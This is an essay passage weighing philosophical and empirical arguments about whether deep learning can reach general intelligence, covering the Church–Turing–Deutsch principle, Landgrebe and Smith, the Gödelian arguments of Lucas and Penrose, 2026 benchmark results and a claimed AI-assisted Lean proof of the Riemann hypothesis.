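The second premise is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which people sometimes confuse with the older Church–Turing thesis. The older thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every computation a person could do by following definite rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that philosophers of mind often misunderstand it. The thesis doesn't imply that a computer can simulate a brain, because a brain may not work by following such rules.

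*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, by the physicist David Deutsch (1985), turned the Church-Turing thesis into a claim about nature. Deutsch's principle holds that a universal computer operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the simulation from the original, even statistically. "By finite means" requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine moves, the motion depends only on a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the motion.

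An ordinary Turing machine does not meet this standard in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot.

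Deutsch presents the principle as an empirical claim with the same standing as other physical principles, such as the conservation of energy. Logic alone doesn't exclude a physical device that could determine whether any given program will ever stop. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, treats the principle as an unsolved problem, although he says most educated people in the West already believe it "whether they realize it or not". The second premise is therefore a conjecture, though it is consistent with known physics.

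*Computation and the Brain* argues that a Turing machine could compute any well-defined function, so it could mimic any brain whose inputs and outputs are described by some function. But some well-defined functions are not computable by any Turing machine, including the one that determines whether a given program eventually stops. The argument therefore works only if the brain's function is computable, which is the point in dispute.

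The physical argument needs only a weaker version of the principle, one that allows small errors in the simulation. Heat and other random disturbances affect real neurons all the time, and people remain intelligent. A simulation with errors no larger than these would soon diverge from the brain it copied, but it would plausibly still produce realistic thought, just as two weather simulations with slightly different starting conditions diverge but both produce realistic weather. An ordinary computer might still be far too slow if thinking depended on delicate quantum effects across many particles, since describing the general state of n two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰ for only 300 particles.

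Even if every premise of the simulation argument is true, it shows only that networks can represent what a brain does. A simulated brain would get its behaviour from measurements of a real brain and equations for its parts, not from gradient descent, so it wouldn't be a deep-learning system. Training a network doesn't require that knowledge of brains, but it does require data, computing time and a suitable inductive bias. Either approach could therefore succeed where the other fails.

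### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the claim against the physical argument and against appeals to universal approximation. They are materialists and don't suppose that minds contain anything non-physical. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

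1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically, and mathematical models can capture such behaviour only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A complicated system is complex in their sense only if it evolves, stays away from equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states.

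A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average over all possible runs. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic. One person who tosses for long enough gets heads about half the time, and so does a crowd in which everyone tosses once. Now suppose that each person first picks at random either a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails, and keeps it. The crowd still gets half heads, but each person gets only heads or only tails forever. This process is non-ergodic because it splits into two regions that no run ever leaves.

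Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across players is

½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. If everyone starts with 100 dollars and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,000 dollars, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few enormous winners account for the difference.

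A machine-learning model's low error on training examples guarantees low error later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so that the distribution will always have changed by the time anyone uses the model, and that no sample of human behaviour can therefore be adequate.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't support this conclusion. The player with a trick coin can predict every later toss after seeing one. The gamble has an exact one-line model, and a learner who watched enough rounds could estimate the two factors and calculate both averages. Non-ergodicity is also different from a change in distribution. The cycle of the seasons is ergodic, since one long record contains every season in the right proportion, but a model trained only on summer weather will do badly in winter.

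Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which in their view lack its recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on those patterns being absent, which the paper doesn't prove. Human life contains many recurring patterns, from grammar to the working week. Even where the distribution does change, losing a guarantee doesn't imply failure.

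### Their objections to brain simulation

Landgrebe and Smith object to the physical argument, correctly pointing out that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture. They add that known physics gives only very incomplete models of nature, suited mostly to artificial or idealised settings.

Their second objection is that simulating a brain requires its equations and its starting state. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves by the operator

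U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H describes the energies and interactions of its parts and ħ is a constant of nature. For a brain, one would have to specify H and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this, and probably nobody ever will. But the objection assumes that the simulation has to copy one particular brain down to its particles. If thinking depends mainly on the larger-scale behaviour of cells, a much coarser model might be enough. Which level of detail is enough is an open empirical question.

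The third objection is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This does not undermine the physical argument, because a living person's brain also follows only one course of events and cannot forecast the world in general. An exact simulation of that brain, given the same kinds of signals, would deal with the world as well as the person does.

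### From no complete model to no general intelligence

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replied to the first edition of the book, and most of the replies also apply to the new paper. Rapaport says the claim that people "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that no mathematical method now known can do it or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second but give evidence only for the first.

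A proof that the necessary models are impossible would resemble the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable argument. In their book, they grant that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution that leaders in the field have ruled out, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still assert that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. But they also describe their claim as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the relevant models and call it compatible with simulation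 being possible in principle, which makes it a forecast about what people will manage to do.

Rapaport's other main reply is that general intelligence may not require a complete model. In Rapaport's terms, a machine simulates a brain's behaviour if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that emulation is the only route to human-level intelligence. But human abilities vary, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range. Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

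The book's standard for machines is also higher than people meet. It says that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that no one can get this where complex systems are involved, but human drivers don't have it either. Its examples of failures caused by inadequate models include missing a pun and answering a cry for help with a routine question, and people sometimes do both. Partial models can even be an advantage. Citing the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, Rapaport argues that every model has to ignore most of the world, because a thinker that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed by detail to act.

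People also build things that they cannot fully analyse. Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example of non-ergodic behaviour is a bottle of water that someone heats or shakes. A boiling kettle is non-ergodic by that standard, but people can make a working kettle without predicting the path of each molecule. Similarly, engineers who train a network don't need equations for the intelligence they hope to produce.

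None of this shows that deep learning will succeed. Rapaport thinks that language models like ChatGPT only appear to reason and understand, and expects general intelligence to need other methods as well, such as explicit rules for common sense. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith show at most that statistical modelling by neural networks won't be enough by itself, but their argument about changing distributions doesn't establish even that.

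### Limited experience in a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith's argument involves two complex systems, the brain and the world in which it acts. If the difficulty lies in the world, it affects people too. A child hears a limited sample of sentences, grows up in one place and then has to deal with jobs, inventions and people that didn't exist when the child was learning. The future differs from the child's past as it does from a network's training data, so if a changing distribution made general intelligence impossible, people wouldn't have it.

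Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. But adult brains have been prepared by years of experience and, before that, by evolution. More importantly, if brains are physical and do respond adequately, then a physical process can produce adequate responses to a non-ergodic world without a complete model of it. To exclude machines, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no computer could carry out a process that works as well. They have shown only that a complete model of the brain is out of reach at present.

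People may learn in some way that gradient descent cannot match. They learn from far less text than language models do, and they keep learning throughout their lives. These differences are a reason to doubt particular training methods, and engineers can investigate them without settling whether brains are ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is false, because some trained controllers have correctly added numbers far longer than any in their training. A weaker prediction, limited to situations that are new in some deeper way, could still be true. But "new" would then need an independent definition, as "near" does in the argument about fitted functions.

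### The Gödelian argument

The second impossibility argument rests on a theorem about formal systems, not on how hard brains are to model. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all definite enough for a machine to check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence G(F) about numbers that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which is the opposite of G(F). Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), and so G(F) is true.

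Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that no machine is a complete model of a mind:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a given human mind can do.
2. The machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
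5. Therefore the person can do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds such sentences automatically, without end, has another that it cannot prove. Random choices don't help, because a machine that chooses at random only among valid steps still proves nothing outside the system. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

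The standard objection is to the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) notes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if a person's mathematical reasoning were equivalent to F, the person, like the machine, would presumably be unable to establish that F is consistent.

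People have good reasons to believe that some simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, are consistent. But a system equivalent to a whole mathematician might be as complicated as a brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* credits the philosopher Paul Benacerraf with the objection that people might never understand their own system well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. But a machine with outside help could also learn things that it can't prove alone, so this reply doesn't distinguish people from machines.

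Lucas also argued that people are entitled to assert their own consistency. They contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. Lucas added that thought would be impossible without assuming consistency. But an assumption that people have to make could still be false. Lucas himself mentions that early set theory seemed like common sense and turned out to be inconsistent.

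C. H. Whiteley made a similar point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and other people can see that it is. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas's mind differs in kind from theirs.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and disputes that machines have the weakness. It argues that the usual formula for consistency demands too much, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in another sense, which covers the derivations it actually makes. But a machine still cannot prove the usual formula, so Lucas could restate his argument using that formula, and the standard reply would still be needed.

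### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second contains a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Penrose (1996) restates it in a reply to critics. In outline:

1. Suppose that F captures all the methods of mathematical proof available to me, or, for short, that I am F.
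2. My methods are sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. Therefore G(F′) is true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′), but I have just derived it from the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ adds to F.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers finds this version much stronger than Lucas's but thinks the error is in the second step. The claim that I know for certain that I am sound leads to a contradiction without any assumption about computers. Gödel's method yields a sentence S that means "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe S. But that is what S means, so I do believe S. A non-computable mind would have the same problem, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no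 reason to reject the idea that minds are computable.

Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner asserts only statements of the form "program P never stops". He imagines a non-computable reasoner that asserts every true statement of this form and no false ones. It can trust itself without contradiction because Chalmers's sentence S does not have this form. This shows that a limited form of self-trust is coherent, but not that people have it. A sound program could not be certain that it would be sound no matter which program it turned out to be, but it could still be sound without that certainty, and people may be in the same position.

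Penrose accepts as "logical possibilities" that people might follow an unknowable procedure or that their mathematical understanding might be unsound. He finds these implausible, since he sees no obvious reason why natural selection would have produced such a sophisticated procedure in our ancestors. That may be a reason to doubt that minds are computers, but a proof would have to rule out both possibilities. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

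### Why the argument is not about deep learning

If the Gödelian argument worked, it would apply equally to a trained network, a hand-written program and a cell-by-cell simulation of a brain, because it doesn't depend on layers, weights or training. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious machines, lists it among the objections to Turing machines in general, and so to all digital computers. Adding a chain of thought, a memory or a set of tools would make no difference, since the whole system would still be a program. The argument would also apply to a universal quantum computer, which computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute. Penrose therefore looks for new, non-computable physics in the brain. Such physics would also refute the second premise of the physical argument.

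If anything, neural networks make the argument harder to apply. Penrose supposes that people could recognise that the formal system F is sound by examining its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers points out that a network doesn't divide into axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an equivalent formal system, but its rules might be as hard to understand as the network. Gödel's theorem also restricts only consistent systems, and current language models assert falsehoods and contradict themselves.

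Lucas's conclusion, even if true, would also not rule out general intelligence in a machine. He concludes that no machine can do everything a mind can do, but he calls the question that defeats the machine "rather niggling, even trivial" and accepts that machines may surpass people in nearly every other respect. A machine could still score 100 per cent under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues if it matched a well-educated adult on every ordinary test but could not establish its own Gödel sentence.

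## Whether a working system would settle the question

Every impossibility argument would fail if somebody built a deep-learning system that everyone accepted as generally intelligent. Some researchers think deep learning has already produced a generally intelligent system, while others have looked at the same systems and concluded that it hasn't. They disagree about what general intelligence is, whether the tests measure it, and how much of a system's success comes from the network.

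### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, they think general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, working the way humans do, or superhuman abilities.

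Chen and his co-authors then consider three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in Turing's test. In a study from March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second level is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

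Much of the essay answers objections by comparing models with people. The four researchers answer the objection that models state falsehoods confidently by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. They also reject the objection that models don't act unless prompted. In a reply quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

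In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus respond that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and his co-authors have replaced this with high scores on tests. Developers can train models on the tests or on similar material, so the scores may not carry over to real work. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Trained pigeons can sort new photographs by whether they contain people, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. Marcus gives a longer version of the response in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

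Some of this dispute is only about the definition. Both sides agree that the models of early 2026 did not form goals of their own. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors count this against general intelligence and Chen and his co-authors don't, so no experiment could decide between them. Whether general intelligence requires a body is also a matter of definition. Goldfeder and colleagues, who cite the *Nature* essay as a product of confusion over the term AGI, mention Steve Wozniak's proposed test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chen and his co-authors think that requiring movement is biased towards humans, but their own definition already takes humans as the standard, as the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out in a comment at Daily Nous. They could answer that making coffee is not a cognitive task, but that would require deciding which tasks are cognitive.

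The disagreement about inner processes is partly factual. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but the models used different criteria and gave confident answers when there was little evidence, whereas people held back. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors take this as evidence that people and models judge differently even when their outputs match. But unwarranted confidence is part of the output, so a better test of behaviour would penalise it.

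Whether the process matters when the behaviour is equally good again depends on the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment at Daily Nous, uses the giant table of stored replies to argue that it does. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that when we judge other people by their behaviour, we rely on knowing that they work much as we do. This is a fair objection to defining intelligence by behaviour alone, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular model, because no table of that size could exist and a real system that passes must be doing something else. The objection also conflicts with the original meaning that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors defend, because the table would count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite in support.

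The plainly factual claims in the reply are that models do badly on tasks unlike their training, have trouble with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Experiments can test these claims, and the results can change as models change. The reply also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because companies may be slow to adopt a capable system and because the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which the reply also cites, leaves out economic value.

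*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, objects more to the question than to the argument. It criticizes Chen and his co-authors for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith object to test scores because a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen when a test's questions and answers are on the web and enter the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. In one study, researchers hid incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, and commercial models could guess the hidden options. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in every setting.

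Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. Leading systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results, because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test that includes code from private sources, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that longer and harder tasks caused part of the drop.

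The two problems with SWE-bench Verified bias scores in opposite directions. Leaked solutions make models look better than they are, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct repairs, which made models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith say that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence but are not evidence against it, and that it would be a mistake to treat them as support for their own claim of impossibility.

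They also apply their argument about changing distributions to tests, saying that even a fairly earned high score doesn't show that a model will handle different tasks. The same is true of human examinations. The usual remedy is to keep setting new kinds of task.

### Puzzles made to resist memorisation

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he designed to measure how efficiently a system learns, has followed this course. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept the coloured grids but made the hidden rules harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. In both versions the organisers keep some of the tasks secret.

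| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

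*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports the first of these scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports the March scores and the finding that people could solve all the games. The November scores appear in two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Secret tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they don't prevent its developers from training it on similar puzzles once the format is public. On each new format, the best models initially scored close to zero on tasks that people could do at first sight. Under a definition based on learning speed, this is evidence that those models were not generally intelligent. But systems built around neural networks reached high scores within eighteen months on one format and within eight months, from March to November 2026, on the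 other. The second result shows that networks are not by nature unable to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules.

A sceptic can fairly ask how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on a fourth format that its developers had never seen. Chollet suggested in 2024 that general AI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is usable, but no single score can show that a system meets it, because somebody may later invent another such task.

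Critics of the sceptics object that such demands keep changing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that they will change their minds when AI does a certain thing, and then deny that they ever doubted it. The complaint is justified when someone names a test in advance and drops it afterwards, but not when someone keeps the same definition and builds new tests because the old ones no longer measure it.

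### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics had a test that people named long in advance. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend beyond the values of s for which the sum makes sense, to complex numbers of the form a + bi. Riemann conjectured that whenever ζ(s) is zero and a lies between 0 and 1, a is exactly ½. An equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to x differs from the integral of 1/ln t, taken from 2 to x, by at most a constant times √x · ln x. For x equal to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes and the integral is off by only about 38,000. The conjecture says that the error never becomes much larger than √x.

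On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. It confirmed that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written checker went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas without finding an error.

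The contamination objection in its usual form doesn't apply to a new theorem, because the answer to an open problem can't be in the training data. Software can also check the proof, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that language models used as graders give higher marks to long answers and respectable-looking citations, but neither affects a proof checker's result.

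Two weaker versions of the objection remain: that the methods were in the training data even though the answer wasn't, and that the problem had stayed open because few people had tried it. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argued that AI solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of those problems had been neglected. Many people have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the second version doesn't apply to it, but the first might explain part of the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But human mathematicians also build on known results, and combining them correctly into a proof that nobody had found in 167 years is a kind of reasoning in any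 ordinary sense of the word.

The other remaining problem is selection. Unlike the score on a fixed set of questions, a list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed. This matters for estimating the model's reliability, but a single success is enough to show that something is possible.

The proof contradicts several predictions. Six weeks earlier, Landgrebe and Smith had written that machines would not cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training, but much of this proof consisted of such sequences. The proof also counts against the argument that a fitted function can't reason because it fails far from its examples. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that rigorous tests would always expose AI systems of the next few decades as decoys. Few tests are more rigorous than Lean, but it checks an argument, not whether a system thinks as people do, so they could keep their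 prediction for human-like thought as a whole.

The proof contradicts none of the theorems about what networks can compute or learn, because none of them rules out finding one particular proof over months of step-by-step work. It also doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, since it is a derivation inside a formal system. The AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP released three days later are also strong evidence of mathematical ability, and they don't refute any theorem about networks either.

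Some philosophers dispute that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Rubinstein's guide for human readers shows how far off such a proof is. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. But De Toffoli and Duede's objection concerns the meaning of "proof", and someone who accepts their definition can still believe that the hypothesis is true and that the steps are valid.

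Proving a theorem does not show general intelligence either. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a special-purpose success that didn't generalise to much else. He expects the methods to work less well in medicine or business, where no program can check each step. That forecast is reasonable, but the comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and hold conversations. Still, a model could prove hard theorems without being able to do nearly everything that people can do.

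### Easy questions, asked many times

A few days after the Riemann announcement, a team at Google released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group contains an original question and three close variants. The models tested could reason at length but could not search the web or run code.

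The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter main measure, a model passes a group of four questions only if it answers each question four times and gets all 16 answers right. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent.

Requiring 16 correct answers will lower any score below 100 per cent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had been right 97.8 per cent of the time, its average, with errors scattered at random, it would have passed only

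0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of the groups. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

These results are good evidence of uneven ability, but they don't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question without tools. On the questions that made it into the final test, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. Nobody asked the same people the same question four times. The selection also favoured people. The team kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and it discarded a whole group of questions if fewer than three of the four people had solved the original. The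 models' error rates are therefore probably higher on this test than on easy questions in general.

About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving arithmetic and logic. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise, or missed a changed detail in a puzzle and solved the familiar version, much as Marcus and other critics would predict.

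How much this matters again depends on the definition. By Chollet's standard, the test shows that in late 2026 people could still find tasks that were easy for them and hard for many models, though finding such tasks took some searching. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors include reliability in general intelligence, so repeated failures on simple questions are serious by their definition. Chen and his co-authors would answer that people have blind spots too. A system with a serious weakness in vision would score lower under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but all of these definitions allow for a system that proves theorems and sometimes miscounts mugs. Another test could not establish what to call such a system.

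### Whether the success belongs to deep learning

Even a system that everyone agreed was generally intelligent would settle the question only if it were a deep-learning system. Claude's proof depended on Lean, Mathlib and Alpöge, and Marcus argues that each of them deserves much of the credit. Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. Lean is a program with explicit logical rules, the kind of program that critics of pure deep learning have long recommended.

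Marcus sees successes of this kind as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its competitor, and describes a good hybrid as the right set of tools for a given job. He calls the approach only "a starting point", because that system was built for one purpose and a general system would have to choose its own methods.

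Critics reply that the thesis has become weaker over time. They say Marcus used to argue that language models were the wrong approach, and now counts a language model that calls a code interpreter as a success for the alternative. Marcus's defenders point out that the 2018 critique already treated deep learning as one tool among many. Both sides can be partly right. The success of hybrids supports the claim that networks work better with symbolic tools, but it is weak evidence that networks can't reason well without them, since the same network might have managed alone with more effort.

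Humanity's First Exam provides some evidence on the second claim, because it allowed no tools. Questions on arithmetic, sorting and following symbolic rules were among those the best models answered most reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3 per cent of the symbolic groups of questions and 90.2 per cent of the visual ones. If networks were good at recognising patterns and poor at manipulating symbols, one would expect the reverse. Written reasoning matters a great deal for the symbolic questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on them fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its score on the visual ones fell by only about 3 points. The questions are easy, however, so these results don't show that a network could handle a proof of 17 million lines without a checker.

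One way to divide the credit is to consider the system without each part. Lean can reject false steps and fill in some routine ones, but something else has to propose what to try. If a random generator did that instead of Claude, the system would be a form of universal search, which takes impossibly long for anything complicated. Without Lean, Claude might have found the same ideas, but nobody could have trusted an argument of that length. So Lean was probably essential for establishing the result, but most of the machine's contribution to finding it came from a trained network. Mathematicians still get credit for their own work when they check it in Lean, and a system like this still fits a definition of deep learning that requires behaviour to come mainly from a trained network.

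Alpöge's part is harder to set aside, because a human expert is not a tool. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right situation in which to apply them. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. For sums up to a number X, for example, Claude proposed repeating a construction √X times, a suggestion that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Marcus concludes that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have had to guide it. That doesn't follow, since human mathematicians also rely on advice from colleagues. Still, this proof shows what a person and a network can do together, and it doesn't establish that the network could have done it alone.

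Other results involve much less guidance. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. These are better evidence of what a system can do without expert guidance, although people still chose the problems.

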